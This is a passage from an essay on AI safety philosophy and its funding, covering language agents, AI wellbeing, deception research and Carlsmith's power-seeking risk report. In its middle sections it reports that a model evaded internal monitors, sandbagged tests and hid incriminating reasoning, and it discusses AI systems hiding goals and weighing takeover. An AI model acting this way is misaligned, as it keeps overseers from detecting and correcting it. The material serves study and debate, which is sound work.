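The fellows who worked on shutdown mostly treated an AI system as a set of preferences and asked how it would choose. Other fellows drew on the philosophy of mind, language and science to ask what such a system believes and wants, if anything, and how people could find out. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini wrote two papers about language agents, which are AI systems that plan in natural language. They argued in one that these agents are safer than other kinds of AI, and in the other that people may be wronging them.

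### The case for language agents

A language model can write a plan, but by itself it can't form lasting memories or carry the plan out over several days. A language agent surrounds the model with a program that keeps a file of English sentences about what the agent has observed and what it should achieve, passes the relevant ones to the model, and acts on the plan the model writes.

In 2023, researchers at Stanford and Google filled a simulated town called Smallville with language agents. Each began with a short description of its job, relationships and goals. The program recorded each agent's observations and used GPT-3.5 to score their importance, draw general conclusions from them and plan the agent's day. One agent, whose description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, invited every resident and asked what activities they would like.

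In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents ease three problems in making AI systems do what people want.

Developers often train a system with a numerical score that doesn't quite capture what they want, a problem called reward misspecification. One team wanted an agent to stack red Lego bricks on blue ones and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's bottom. The agent learned to turn the red brick upside down. A developer can simply tell a language agent to put the red brick on the blue one, and the model interprets this to mean that flipping the brick isn't enough.

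In **goal misgeneralisation**, a system learns a goal that fits its training but differs from the intended one elsewhere. In one experiment, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When it later had to choose between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem, it tended to choose the gem, because its training had not settled whether colour or shape mattered. The developer of a language agent can tell it which one matters.

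Large neural networks are hard to interpret, in that nobody can easily say why one produced a particular output. A language agent has such a network inside it, but its goals and plans are English sentences that people can read. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini compare this to the way people understand their colleagues by asking for their reasons, even though they can't read their neurons.

The obvious weakness is that developers also train the language model with numerical scores. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini mention that models trained on human approval tend to tell users what they expect to hear. Plain English instructions avoid a misspecified score, but the model that interprets them was still trained on one.

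#### How much safer?

To put numbers on the argument, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini start from Carlsmith's estimate of the chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) leads to an existential catastrophe because people lose control of it. The estimate multiplies four probabilities, each conditional on the earlier claims being true. They then illustrate how a larger or smaller effect from language agents would change the estimate.

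| Claim | Carlsmith | Larger effect | Smaller effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that perform as well | 40% | 4% | 20% |
| Some systems meet inputs that cause them to seek power | 65% | 32.5% | 49% |
| Their power-seeking permanently disempowers humanity | 40% | 4% | 20% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| **All four** | **10%** | **0.05%** | **1.9%** |

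The larger effect reduces the risk by a factor of 200 and the smaller one by a factor of about five. They think the risk should fall by a factor of roughly ten.

These figures also depend on what companies build. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expect companies to favor language agents because they plan well, are easy to use, and can explain themselves to customers. But a 10% chance that AGI takes another form, with Carlsmith's 10% risk, would alone add one percentage point to the overall risk. An overall risk estimate of 0.05% therefore requires more than 99.5% confidence that AGI will be a language agent.

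A safer agent may also be more useful to people with bad intentions. The critic Yum argued that work on aligning AI systems is therefore likely to reduce safety overall. In a 2024 reply, "Is Alignment Unsafe?", Kirk-Giannini shared many of Yum's concerns but pointed out that the original paper's central claim covered only catastrophes from loss of control. That's a fair reading, but it means the total risk from AI may fall by much less than the table suggests, or even rise.

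The paper had some influence among philosophers. The Global Priorities Institute's agenda on AI cited 2023 work by Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini as an example of threat modelling. When they posted their contest entry online, a sceptical commenter asked why they hadn't discussed attacks on the underlying model, and what would make the world safe in the long run if language agents did work.

### Can people rely on what an agent writes?

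Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini considered whether an advanced model might develop goals of its own and write plans that secretly served them. They thought this would be difficult because the program gives the model no indication that its answers control an agent, and the model has no memory between calls. To pursue a long-term plan, it would have to leave notes in a file that people can read. They also suggested having an older model grade each plan for danger, or requiring ten copies of the model to agree before the agent acts.

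These replies suit the agents of 2023, in which a separate program sent prompts to an ordinary chat model. Companies now train models to carry out long tasks with tools, so a model has plenty of evidence that its words lead to actions. Such models usually write out their reasoning first, in what is called a chain of thought, and companies monitor it for signs of trouble. The chain of thought is therefore a good test of the claim that people can learn an agent's intentions by reading its text.

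Some contrary evidence already existed in 2023. Miles Turpin and colleagues put hints in their prompts, such as a remark that the user thought the answer was B, and found that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 sometimes produced reasoning for the suggested answer without mentioning the hint. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini replied that nobody would give a language agent biased prompts, and that they couldn't reproduce the effect with GPT-4. But an agent that reads emails and web pages will encounter biased text whatever its developers intend.

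More recent evidence is more worrying. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on a test without being caught, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text, and thinks the danger may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

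Several OpenAI researchers had anticipated the problem in a 2025 paper they co-wrote, which called monitoring a model's reasoning valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*. Future model designs could make the problem worse. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026), Astra uses looped transformers, which pass their work through the same layers repeatedly and can therefore do more reasoning before they output any text. The safety experts Fortune quotes worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning.

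The same overview also reports some results that favour Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's view. OpenAI found that Astra stays within its authorised scope more reliably than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. If the flags came partly from reading the chain of thought, the drop is weaker evidence than it looks. The evasion appeared largely in tests where people had told the model to evade.

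So developers seem able to tell a capable system in English what they want and mostly get it, as the paper predicted. The paper also predicted that people could detect and disable dangerous agents by reading their plans, and it lowered the probability of permanent disempowerment for that reason. This prediction has held up less well. If that probability returns to Carlsmith's 40% and the others stay the same, the total risk rises from 0.05% to 0.5%, or from 1.9% to 3.7%. Both totals are well below 10%, so a weaker version of the argument survives.

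Goldstein's later work treats detection as one protection among several. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) describe four ways humanity might survive: AI may never become powerful enough to destroy humanity, people may ban the dangerous research, powerful systems may have no goal that leads them to destroy humanity, or people may detect and disable any that have such a goal. Disaster requires all four to fail. If each had an independent 50% chance of failing, the risk would be about 6%, and at 90% each it would be about 66%. The failures may well not be independent, since training that gives a system a dangerous goal could also teach it to hide that goal.

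### Could a language agent have wellbeing?

The safety argument works even if language agents only behave as though they had beliefs and desires. The argument about wellbeing needs them to have real ones. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, in *AI Wellbeing*, a paper that the CAIS fellowship supported, argue roughly as follows:

1. Language agents have beliefs and desires.
2. On the leading theories of wellbeing, an agent with beliefs and desires can possess some of the things that make a life go well.
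3. Anything that can possess such goods has wellbeing, whether or not it is conscious.

#### Beliefs and desires

On one popular theory, to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. The agent planning the party seems to meet this condition. On another theory, a system has whatever beliefs and desires make the best sense of its behaviour. It's hard to explain the agent's many conversations without mentioning the party. Many philosophers of mind also require an internal state that has a meaning and causes behaviour. The sentences in the agent's file have meanings, and the program makes them affect what the agent does.

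Some theories imply the opposite. A few philosophers tie desire to feelings of pleasure, and others define belief by the detailed workings of the human mind, which a language agent doesn't share.

Critics have also questioned whether the agents' behaviour and design support the premise. If an agent's file records that the café closes at five, but the model keeps planning visits at six, it's unclear whether the agent believes the sentence or merely stores it. This objection will weaken if agents become more consistent, but it counts against the claim that the crude agents of 2023 already had beliefs.

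#### Three theories of wellbeing

Hedonists hold that a life goes better the more pleasure and the less pain it contains. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini concede that if pleasure is a distinctive feeling, language agents probably have none. But many philosophers think an experience is pleasant because the person having it wants it. On one version of this view, pleasure represents an increase in desire satisfaction. Developers could add a step in which the model judges, after each action, how much it advanced the agent's goals. That step would produce a sentence reporting success, which only someone already committed to an unusual theory of pleasure would call enjoyment.

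The argument is stronger on desire theories, which say that a life goes well when one gets what one wants. If an agent wants to hold a party and the party takes place, the agent is better off. But some urges don't seem to matter. Warren Quinn imagined having a disposition to turn on every radio he saw, and it's hard to believe that turning on each one would improve his life. Chris Heathwood therefore counts only desires for things that genuinely attract a person. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that an agent might be genuinely attracted to an action when it reasons its way there from its basic goals, as language agents do. A critic can say that attraction involves feeling, and that an agent can reason its way to an action without feeling anything.

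Objective list theories count things such as knowledge, friendship and achievement as good for people whether or not they want them. An agent with reliable methods for forming beliefs might have knowledge. As a possible case of achievement, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point to Voyager, an agent built on GPT-4 to play Minecraft. Each time Voyager worked out how to make an item, it saved the instructions in a library and used them to make more complicated things. If developing its abilities is good for an agent, Voyager may have benefited.

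*Are current AI systems capable of well-being?* (2025) rejects all three cases, arguing that the leading versions of these theories don't imply that current systems have wellbeing. Much depends on which versions one chooses, and the argument from hedonism in particular works only with a favourable version.

#### Does wellbeing require consciousness?

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents might be conscious. This is their first reply to the common view that nothing can be good or bad for a being that has no experiences. According to global workspace theory, a mental state is conscious when many parts of the mind have access to it at once, and the agents' shared memory may already meet this condition. Kirk-Giannini returned to the question at the *AI Agency and Wellbeing Workshop* (2023).

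Their main reply is that wellbeing doesn't require consciousness. Most people would prefer a real life to one in a machine that fed them pleasant illusions, which suggests that experience isn't all that matters. People can also become better off while asleep, if something they want happens. If a life can improve without any change in experience, they argue, a being may not need experiences at all to have wellbeing.

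Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini add a thought experiment about a being that behaves exactly like a human but has no experiences. If it acquired a single, permanent experience of plain white, its achievements surely wouldn't start to benefit it at that moment. They think the same would be true if the experience were a constant, mild pleasure.

In *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?*, Veit accepts for the sake of argument that a machine without consciousness can have desires and knowledge, but denies that it can benefit from them. He thinks the thought experiment fails because the added experience has nothing to do with the being's desires. If the being felt satisfaction whenever it got what it wanted, getting it would improve its life. He also compares such machines to plants. An orchid can be healthy, and health may be an objective good, but it doesn't follow that the orchid has wellbeing.

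Veit's revised example shows that adding the right feelings creates wellbeing, but not that there was none before. The orchid is a harder case for his opponents, since they accept that growth may be good for a plant but deny that plants have wellbeing, so they must explain why knowledge gives its possessor wellbeing when growth doesn't. They could say that only goods involving a mental life count, but Veit could then ask why a mental life without feeling should be enough.

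#### Novels, companies and puppets

The argument might also wrongly imply that fictional characters and companies have wellbeing. A novelist may write down a character's beliefs and desires and use them to work out what the character would do in each scene, and companies also seem to want things. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini answer that characters and companies are like puppets, because someone else's thoughts about their behaviour explain it. For example, Microsoft sues Google only because a lawyer has thoughts about what Microsoft is doing.

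This answer may exclude language agents as well. The program prompts a language model to say what an agent with a certain history and goals would do next, which is close to what the novelist does. If the model has beliefs about the agent, the agent is a puppet. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini can avoid this by denying that the model has beliefs of its own, but that denial seems harder to defend as the models improve.

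#### Acting under uncertainty

They don't claim to have proved that AI systems have wellbeing, but they consider it reasonable to be at least 10% confident that some existing systems do, and they recommend extreme caution. They argue by analogy that if you thought there was a 10% chance that the victim in a video was a real person and not a robot, it would clearly be wrong to press a button that tortured them, even if you would win ten dollars.

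The choice in the example is easier than usual because the harm is terrible and the gain is tiny. Most uses of AI bring larger benefits, and nobody knows what would harm a language agent. On a desire theory, a company could create a great deal of wellbeing by running millions of agents with easy goals. This seems like a reason to doubt either the theory or its application to machines.

The two papers are also in tension. One recommends investing in language agents, partly because people can easily disable them, and the other implies that disabling them might harm them. The authors can consistently hold both views because they think harming an AI is permissible when the benefit is large enough. But following the safety advice will create many more of the systems whose treatment worries the authors.

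A third paper by the pair, "The Polarity Problem", asks whether one AI system will dominate or many will compete. The answer would affect both arguments. If many systems had comparable power, people could use some to check others but would also have to manage conflicts between them. "AI Wellbeing" suggests that the concept of wellbeing exists partly to help beings with conflicting goals live together. A single system strong enough to ignore everyone else would have little need for that concept.

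### Deception, honesty and representation

In *AI Deception* (2023), Park, Goldstein and colleagues call a system deceptive if it regularly leads people to believe falsehoods while pursuing an aim other than truth. Unlike many philosophical accounts of lying, this definition doesn't require an intention to deceive, so researchers can use it without first deciding whether a system has beliefs. A chatbot that agrees with everyone because its training rewarded approval would count as deceptive, but one that repeats an error from an encyclopedia would not.

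One of their examples is CICERO, a system that Meta built to play Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayals. They warn that deceptive AI could be used for fraud and election tampering, and that people could lose control of it. They recommend strict risk assessments for systems capable of deception, laws that require bots to identify themselves, and more money for ways to detect and reduce deception.

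A later survey, also called *AI Deception* (2025), takes its definition of deception from research on signalling between animals, which biologists can study without asking what an animal intends. Park and colleagues argue that a range of systems have learned to deceive. The newer survey's main claim is stronger, that any system with enough capability and incentive will inevitably deceive under the right conditions. Tarsney, who had earlier written on longtermism at GPI, argues in an abstract on PhilArchive that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards against deception than people usually apply to each other.

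Honesty is harder to define for a machine. The Center for AI Safety lists Laskowski's planned paper as "Honest, and not Truthful, AI". A system is truthful if what it says is true, and honest if it says what it believes. For example, a model trained before an election could be honest and still name the wrong president. To test a model's honesty, researchers therefore have to find out what it believes, or at least represents, without relying on what it says.

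Harding's paper on representation gives three conditions for saying that a pattern of activity inside a language model represents some property. Roughly, the pattern must carry information about the property, the model must use that information in its task, and it must be possible for the pattern to misrepresent the property.

To choose "are" over "is" in the sentence "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", a model has to register that "keys" is plural. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to read this from the model's internal activity. If the probe succeeds, the information is there, but the model may not be using it. To find out, they can erase the information and see whether the model starts choosing the wrong verb. They can also change the activity so that it indicates a singular subject. If the model then writes "is", it has misrepresented the sentence.

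*Representation in large language models* (2025) criticises Harding for tying each representation to a particular task. On Harding's account, a model could represent the plural when choosing a verb without representing it when translating, and a theory that can't generalise across tasks explains less. Harding could answer that an experiment on one task gives evidence about only that task. For checking honesty, though, the criticism is reasonable, because developers want to know what a model believes in general and not only during a test.

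Some psychologists had suggested that language models might replace people in certain studies of moral judgement. In a joint paper, the fellows Harding, D'Alessandro, Laskowski and Long argued that human participants are indispensable. A model trained on human writing may predict the average answer to a familiar question quite well. But researchers run new studies because they don't know how people will answer, and they can check the model's prediction only by asking people.

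### Robert Long and AI welfare

Long's work on AI sentience during the fellowship included a blog post, listed by the Center for AI Safety, on what to think when a language model claims to be sentient. Such claims are poor evidence of sentience because the model has learned from vast amounts of writing by people who describe their feelings. Denials are also poor evidence if a company trained the model to make them.

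In late 2023, Long and Ethan Perez, a researcher at Anthropic, proposed a way to make self-reports more informative. Developers would train a model to answer checkable questions about itself, then test whether this skill carried over to new kinds of questions. If it did, the model's answers about its own experiences would deserve somewhat more weight. But nobody can check those answers, so researchers would have to assume that the skill extends to questions about consciousness.

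Long later became the head of Eleos AI, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems matter morally. In 2024 he was a lead author of *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, with Harding among his co-authors. The report argues that there is a realistic chance that some AI systems will soon be conscious or have sophisticated agency, and that either might make their interests matter. Its argument from agency resembles Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's, but its claim is more cautious and concerns systems in the near future. It recommends that AI companies acknowledge the issue, assess their systems and prepare policies. Long has perhaps moved further than any other fellow from writing papers towards advising companies, though he chose the subject before CAIS paid him to study it.

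### The special issue of *Philosophical Studies*

Kirk-Giannini and Hendrycks issued their call for papers on AI safety in June 2023. The journal accepted D'Alessandro's paper on moral rules in May 2024 and put it online the following month.

Kirk-Giannini understands AI safety more broadly than the issue's papers on shutdown and power-seeking suggest. *What Is AI Safety?*, which he wrote with Harding, argues that the field should include present harms.

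Even if each of the twelve fellows submitted a paper, at least 19 of the more than 30 submissions CAIS reported came from other people. That suggests real interest among philosophers outside the program, but submitting a paper is easy, and some of those who did may have been funded by GPI or Open Philanthropy. The number of accepted papers by philosophers without such funding would be better evidence, but CAIS doesn't give it.

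## Grants to individual philosophers and paid reviews

Open Philanthropy funded most of the philosophers discussed so far through an institute or a fellowship. It seldom paid for the work of one named philosopher, and only two such grants for AI research are known. In December 2024, Open Philanthropy recommended $885,000 over two years for AI safety research and field-building at the University of Texas at Austin. Tarsney, formerly of GPI, leads the work with the computer scientist Brad Knox, according to Longterm Wiki's *University of Texas at Austin — AI Safety Research*, a copy of the grant record. Open Philanthropy also recommended $80,000 to the University of Illinois for the philosopher Ben Levinstein's research on AI alignment. The two grants total $965,000, about a twentieth of what GPI received. Open Philanthropy describes each in a sentence or two and doesn't link either to a particular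 paper.

### Courses and doctorates

Teaching grants were smaller and more common. A Coefficient Giving program, now closed, paid academics to develop university courses on subjects such as AI alignment, pandemics, effective altruism and longtermism. A mid-career academic could expect $30,000 to $50,000, mainly to cover a summer's salary or release from other teaching. Coefficient Giving hoped each course would run at least three times. It lists 17 past grantees or teams, roughly half of which proposed philosophy courses.

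Levinstein received $58,141 from Open Philanthropy for "Computation and Humanity's Future", a course that covers AI alignment. In July 2022 the University of Washington received $15,524 for a course by Jared Moore, according to Open Philanthropy's *University of Washington — Philosophy of AI Course Development*.

Longtermism was a more popular subject for course grants. Open Philanthropy gave $39,780 for Travis Timmerman's course at Seton Hall and $27,555 for Adam Elga and Calvin Baker's undergraduate seminar at Princeton. Jake Nebel received $33,000 at the University of Southern California in October 2021, according to Good Ventures' *University of Southern California — Course Development Support (Jake Nebel)*. D'Alessandro, one of the CAIS fellows, received $19,000 for a course in Munich, according to Open Philanthropy's *William D'Alessandro course development support*.

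Those six grants total $193,000, less than a quarter of the Texas award. They probably reached more people per dollar than anything else Open Philanthropy paid philosophers to do, since a seminar of 20 students that runs three times reaches 60 students. Open Philanthropy welcomed critical approaches and offered to pay for courses on the case against longtermism as well as the case for it.

The clearest example for doctoral study is a grant of $939,263 to the Future of Humanity Institute for new DPhil (Oxford doctorate) positions, listed in Longterm Wiki's *Future of Humanity Institute — New DPhil Positions*. The institute took people from many disciplines, so philosophers had no priority for the places.

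The grants database understates how many philosophers the money reached. A grant to GPI or CAIS is listed under the organisation's name, even if it pays a philosopher's salary. Staff pay and fees for services, such as the one Thorstad received for reviewing work on AI risk, don't count as grants. Some donors also give through intermediaries, which then make small grants. Manifund is a website where donors fund individual projects. One proposal there, *Teleology, agential risks, and AI well-being*, is a philosopher's request for $12,000 a semester to replace one course and free about six hours a week for work on questions such as whether a conventional computer could really care about anything. If an intermediary funded a similar request out of a larger Open Philanthropy grant, the philosopher's name would not appear in the database.

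### Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI

Joe Carlsmith, an Open Philanthropy employee who trained as a philosopher, released his report on power-seeking AI in April 2021. It became the most widely discussed philosophical work that Open Philanthropy paid for. The report concerns AI systems that make and carry out plans, outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power (such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion), and understand what they could gain from having power over people.

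Carlsmith asked how likely power-seeking AI systems are to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He split the question into six claims and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Claim | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines: building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: people have strong reasons to build them | 80% | 52% |
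| Alignment difficulty: aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| High-impact failures: some misaligned systems seek power over people in ways that matter a great deal | 65% | 14% |
| Disempowerment: this grows until humanity as a whole has lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: the loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

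Multiplied through, that is

$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 0.051.$$

In their paper on language agents, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini used only the last four of Carlsmith's numbers, so they started from 10% rather than 5%. By May 2022, Carlsmith had raised his own estimate for the whole chain to above 10%.

The argument depends largely on the difficulty of alignment, including reward misspecification and goal misgeneralisation. A capable system could also predict which actions would alarm its developers and avoid them until it had more freedom, so testing would reveal less than people hoped. Competition adds to the problem because many groups decide separately whether a system is safe enough. If 20 groups each had an independent 5% chance of misjudging this, there would be a 64% chance that at least one did.

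Smaller disasters might not teach people enough to prevent a large one. Developers could fix the fault that caused an accident and still be unprepared for what the next generation of systems does.

### The reviews

Open Philanthropy asked outsiders to criticise Carlsmith's draft by filling in its questionnaire, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, with a summary of the argument, objections, and a rough probability for each claim. Reviewers returned the questionnaire to a colleague of Carlsmith's and could add private comments that Carlsmith wouldn't see. He published the answers with his replies that December in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021), and later added two more reviews. Twelve reviews are now public. An economist also wrote one but declined to publish it.

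Four of the twelve reviewers were academic philosophers: Levinstein, Tarsney, Thorstad, and David Wallace, who is best known for philosophy of physics. The others included Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, the forecaster Eli Lifland, and the AI researcher Neel Nanda. Leopold Aschenbrenner and Daniel Kokotajlo, who both later worked at OpenAI, were also reviewers.

| | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
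|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| *Philosophers* | | | | | | | |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none given | 2% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| *Others* | | | | | | | |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
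| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects disaster by default, put the total above 77% but didn't follow the same steps. An anonymous software engineer gave 2%, and an anonymous computer scientist gave less than 0.001%.

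The philosophers' median estimate is a little under 3%, and the median of the other eight is between 2% and 9%. That difference means little with so few people, especially since they weren't chosen at random. Open Philanthropy approached some because it expected them to disagree with the report in one direction or the other, and recruited others through a note to GPI, where Tarsney and Thorstad worked. The gap is clearer among the highest estimates, since no philosopher went above 12%, whereas Lifland, Kokotajlo and Soares all gave 30% or more.

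#### What the philosophers disputed

Thorstad's overall estimate is about one in 4.5 million, even though he was more confident than Carlsmith that the systems would be feasible. It is low mostly because he put the probability of alignment difficulty at 0.1% and of disempowerment at 0.5%, while Carlsmith put each at 40%. With Carlsmith's figures for those two claims, Thorstad's overall estimate would be about 0.7%.

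Thorstad complained that the report didn't offer enough positive argument for instrumental convergence, and he doubted that any loss of human power would be permanent. Both complaints are fair but don't obviously support such low probabilities. A poor argument for a claim gives readers no reason to change their estimate of it, and few people would start out 99.9% sure that alignment is not much harder than building something that merely looks aligned.

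Wallace's doubts were mostly about timelines. He gave only a 10% chance that the systems would be feasible by 2070. He also suspected that nobody could build such a system without understanding how its goals work, and doubted that developers would instil goals through anything as crude as training data. Companies have since built increasingly capable agents by training them on enormous amounts of data, often without understanding the agents' goals. Whether today's agents meet Carlsmith's definition is debatable, but if feasibility by 2070 is treated as certain and every other estimate stays the same, Wallace's total rises from 2% to 17%, the highest of the four philosophers, while Carlsmith's rises to 8% and Tarsney's to 6%. If Wallace also stopped believing that building a capable system requires understanding its goals, his 30% estimate for alignment difficulty would presumably rise too.

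Tarsney thought people had a better chance of avoiding high-impact failures. He also raised a more philosophical doubt about whether disempowerment would be a catastrophe, since people might have been wrong to refuse the systems power. If AI systems had interests of their own and were very numerous, for example, a future in which humans decided everything might be unjust to them. Aschenbrenner went further and gave the catastrophe claim a probability of only 50%, partly because the systems' values might turn out better than ours. Replacing Carlsmith's 95% for this claim with Tarsney's 80% lowers the overall risk estimate only from 5.1% to 4.3%.

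Levinstein was more pessimistic than Carlsmith, although several of his comments give reasons for optimism. He noted that humans aren't especially power-seeking, that they might have advantages other than intelligence, and that aligned systems could balance misaligned ones. But he also thought the possibility that people would voluntarily hand power to AI systems deserved more attention. An argument about systems that seek power could easily leave out the case of a company that gives an AI control of its accounts because this is cheaper than hiring someone.

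#### Objections from the other reviewers

Garfinkel questioned the report's picture of a single powerful agent. Building a space station takes thousands of people and many pieces of software, and he suggested that AI systems might work together in the same way. If so, problems could come from how the parts interact, and giving people a role between the parts would be a promising safeguard. Carlsmith partly agreed, replying that Google is in some sense an agent, but anyone who predicts its behaviour by imagining a very large human will often be wrong. Still, he thought much of the important reasoning could happen inside the individual parts, where it would be hard to inspect.

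Garfinkel called himself "somewhat more" optimistic than Carlsmith, though his overall risk estimate was about 13 times lower. None of his six component estimates was more than three times lower than Carlsmith's, but the differences compound when the estimates are multiplied together.

Aschenbrenner (2021) answered the same *Alignment report reviewer questions* in August and based his argument on competition and correction. He compared a misaligned AI to the Chinese state, which he described as a power-seeking agent with the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and a huge army. He argued that rivals generally keep such agents in check and might do the same with AI. A critic could answer that an AI, unlike China, might be able to copy itself and run on its rivals' computers.

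Soares and Kokotajlo worried that a long enough chain of claims can make almost anything look unlikely, because people seldom give any claim a probability above 90%. Six claims at 90% each multiply to 53%, and six at 70% to 12%. The chain also leaves out disasters that don't pass through every step. Kokotajlo's six numbers multiply to 44%, yet he put the overall risk at 65%. According to the Alignment Newsletter, in which Rohin Shah of DeepMind summarises research, Carlsmith regarded the product as a lower bound because it omits those disasters, and would add a couple of percentage points. Shah's numbers gave about 4%.

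Open Philanthropy later paid Good Judgment, a forecasting company, to ask almost the same questions of 21 superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction. The forecasters also answered a new question about whether the chain of claims had misled them.

The format does help readers locate disagreements, though. Thorstad and Carlsmith disagreed by a factor of more than 200,000, but because they gave separate numbers, readers can see that most of the disagreement lay in two claims.

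#### Carlsmith's concession

Garfinkel, like Thorstad, found instrumental convergence the least convincing part of the report. Gallow later objected that although a billion dollars would help him get what he wants, trying to earn it would take too much time and probably fail.

Carlsmith replied that most people would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. Whether an agent seeks power depends on what it wants and how easy power is to get. Suppose an AI system values cooperating with people at 60, taking over at 100, and a failed takeover at 0. It gains from trying only if its chance of success is above 60%. If people treat it better, so that cooperation is worth 90, the threshold rises to 90%, but a system that could take over easily would pass that too.

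In the same exchange, Carlsmith called instrumental convergence one of the weakest parts of his report. For systems that couldn't take over easily, he no longer saw a clean argument for expecting dangerous power-seeking, only a list of difficulties that become more worrying as takeover becomes easier. He also thought, correctly, that he had written more about costs and benefits in the report than his critics acknowledged. The report discusses both limiting what a system can do and making cooperation worthwhile for it.

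Someone who accepts this change to the argument has to ask how capable particular systems are and how well people control them, rather than rely on a general fact about goals. Thorstad later developed his objection into a 2026 paper on instrumental convergence.

According to Carlsmith's CV, a short version of the report appeared in *Essays on Longtermism* (Oxford University Press, 2025). Thorstad, the most sceptical of the named reviewers, was one of the book's editors. The CV also lists a doctoral scholarship from the Future of Humanity Institute. Two other organisations in this history, Open Philanthropy and GPI, supported Carlsmith too, GPI by hosting him as a visitor.

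### Schmidt Sciences and AI2050

Schmidt Sciences lets philosophers work on a wider range of problems. Its AI2050 program assigns each project to one of a list of "hard problems", some of which have little to do with catastrophe.

Linda Eggert was an early-career fellow in philosophy at Oxford when she received her award in 2023, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Linda Eggert*. She is now an assistant professor at Stanford. In her project, "The Ethics of Delegating to AI", she examines what people might lose morally when machines replace human decision-makers. Schmidt Sciences lists the project under the theme of what it means to be human in the age of AI. Most of her work is in non-consequentialist ethics.

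One of her questions is whether people have a right to a human decision. If an algorithm made fewer mistakes than a judge in parole cases, anyone who cares only about outcomes would have a strong reason to use it. But if prisoners have a right to be judged by a person, using it could still wrong them. It is hard to say what this right protects. It might protect a prisoner's interest in hearing the reasons for a decision, in which case a machine that explains its decisions well would satisfy it. But if it protects an interest in being judged by someone who knows what losing one's freedom means, no improvement in the machine's reasoning would be enough. A defender of this second view would have to tell a prisoner whom the judge wrongly keeps in jail that being judged by a person was worth the mistake.

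Atoosa Kasirzadeh's project is closer to what Open Philanthropy funds. She asks how to align the goals of AI systems with human values, and combines philosophy with game theory, systems theory and practical work on language models. The Schmidt Sciences page *Atoosa Kasirzadeh* lists both 2023 and 2024 as the year of her fellowship. She is an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon University, in the philosophy department and a department that studies software and society, and works part-time at Google DeepMind. She has also led a project on the foundations of value alignment for the Future Impact Group.

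The American Philosophical Association also awards AI2050 prizes. The 2025 winners were Raphaël Millière, who writes about what language models can understand, and Mathias Risse, a political philosopher at Harvard. Neither works mainly on existential risk.

### Money for research on AI consciousness

Open Philanthropy took an early interest in machine consciousness, recommending a grant of CAN$295,900 (about $238,000) to Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, while the Future of Humanity Institute still existed. The grant funded a joint project on AI consciousness and on whether AI systems could matter morally for their own sake. It supported postdocs, students, publications and workshops, according to Longterm Wiki's *Mila — Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, and was classified under risks from advanced AI.

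Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors and makes grants, has been the most visible funder since 2025. *Digital sentience funding opportunities*, an announcement with a deadline of 9 July 2025, invited proposals for conferences, mentoring, research on the signs of sentience, and work on how a society could govern itself if some of its AI systems were conscious. Longview's *Research Fellowships on Digital Sentience* also offered researchers at universities $55,000 to $100,000 a year and a research budget worth a tenth of their salary. CAIS had paid its fellows near the top of that range.

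One suggested topic was how to measure positive and negative experiences in a computer. This is first a philosophical problem, because researchers need a theory of what makes a state feel bad before they can count a model's internal state as unpleasant. They might find a state that makes a model avoid certain tasks, as pain makes an animal avoid fire, but that wouldn't be enough to show that the model suffers, since a smoke alarm also reacts to fire and nobody thinks it suffers. Researchers also have no machine known to suffer on which to test a theory. Another topic was whether models can reliably introspect, which Long and Perez had proposed to study in 2023.

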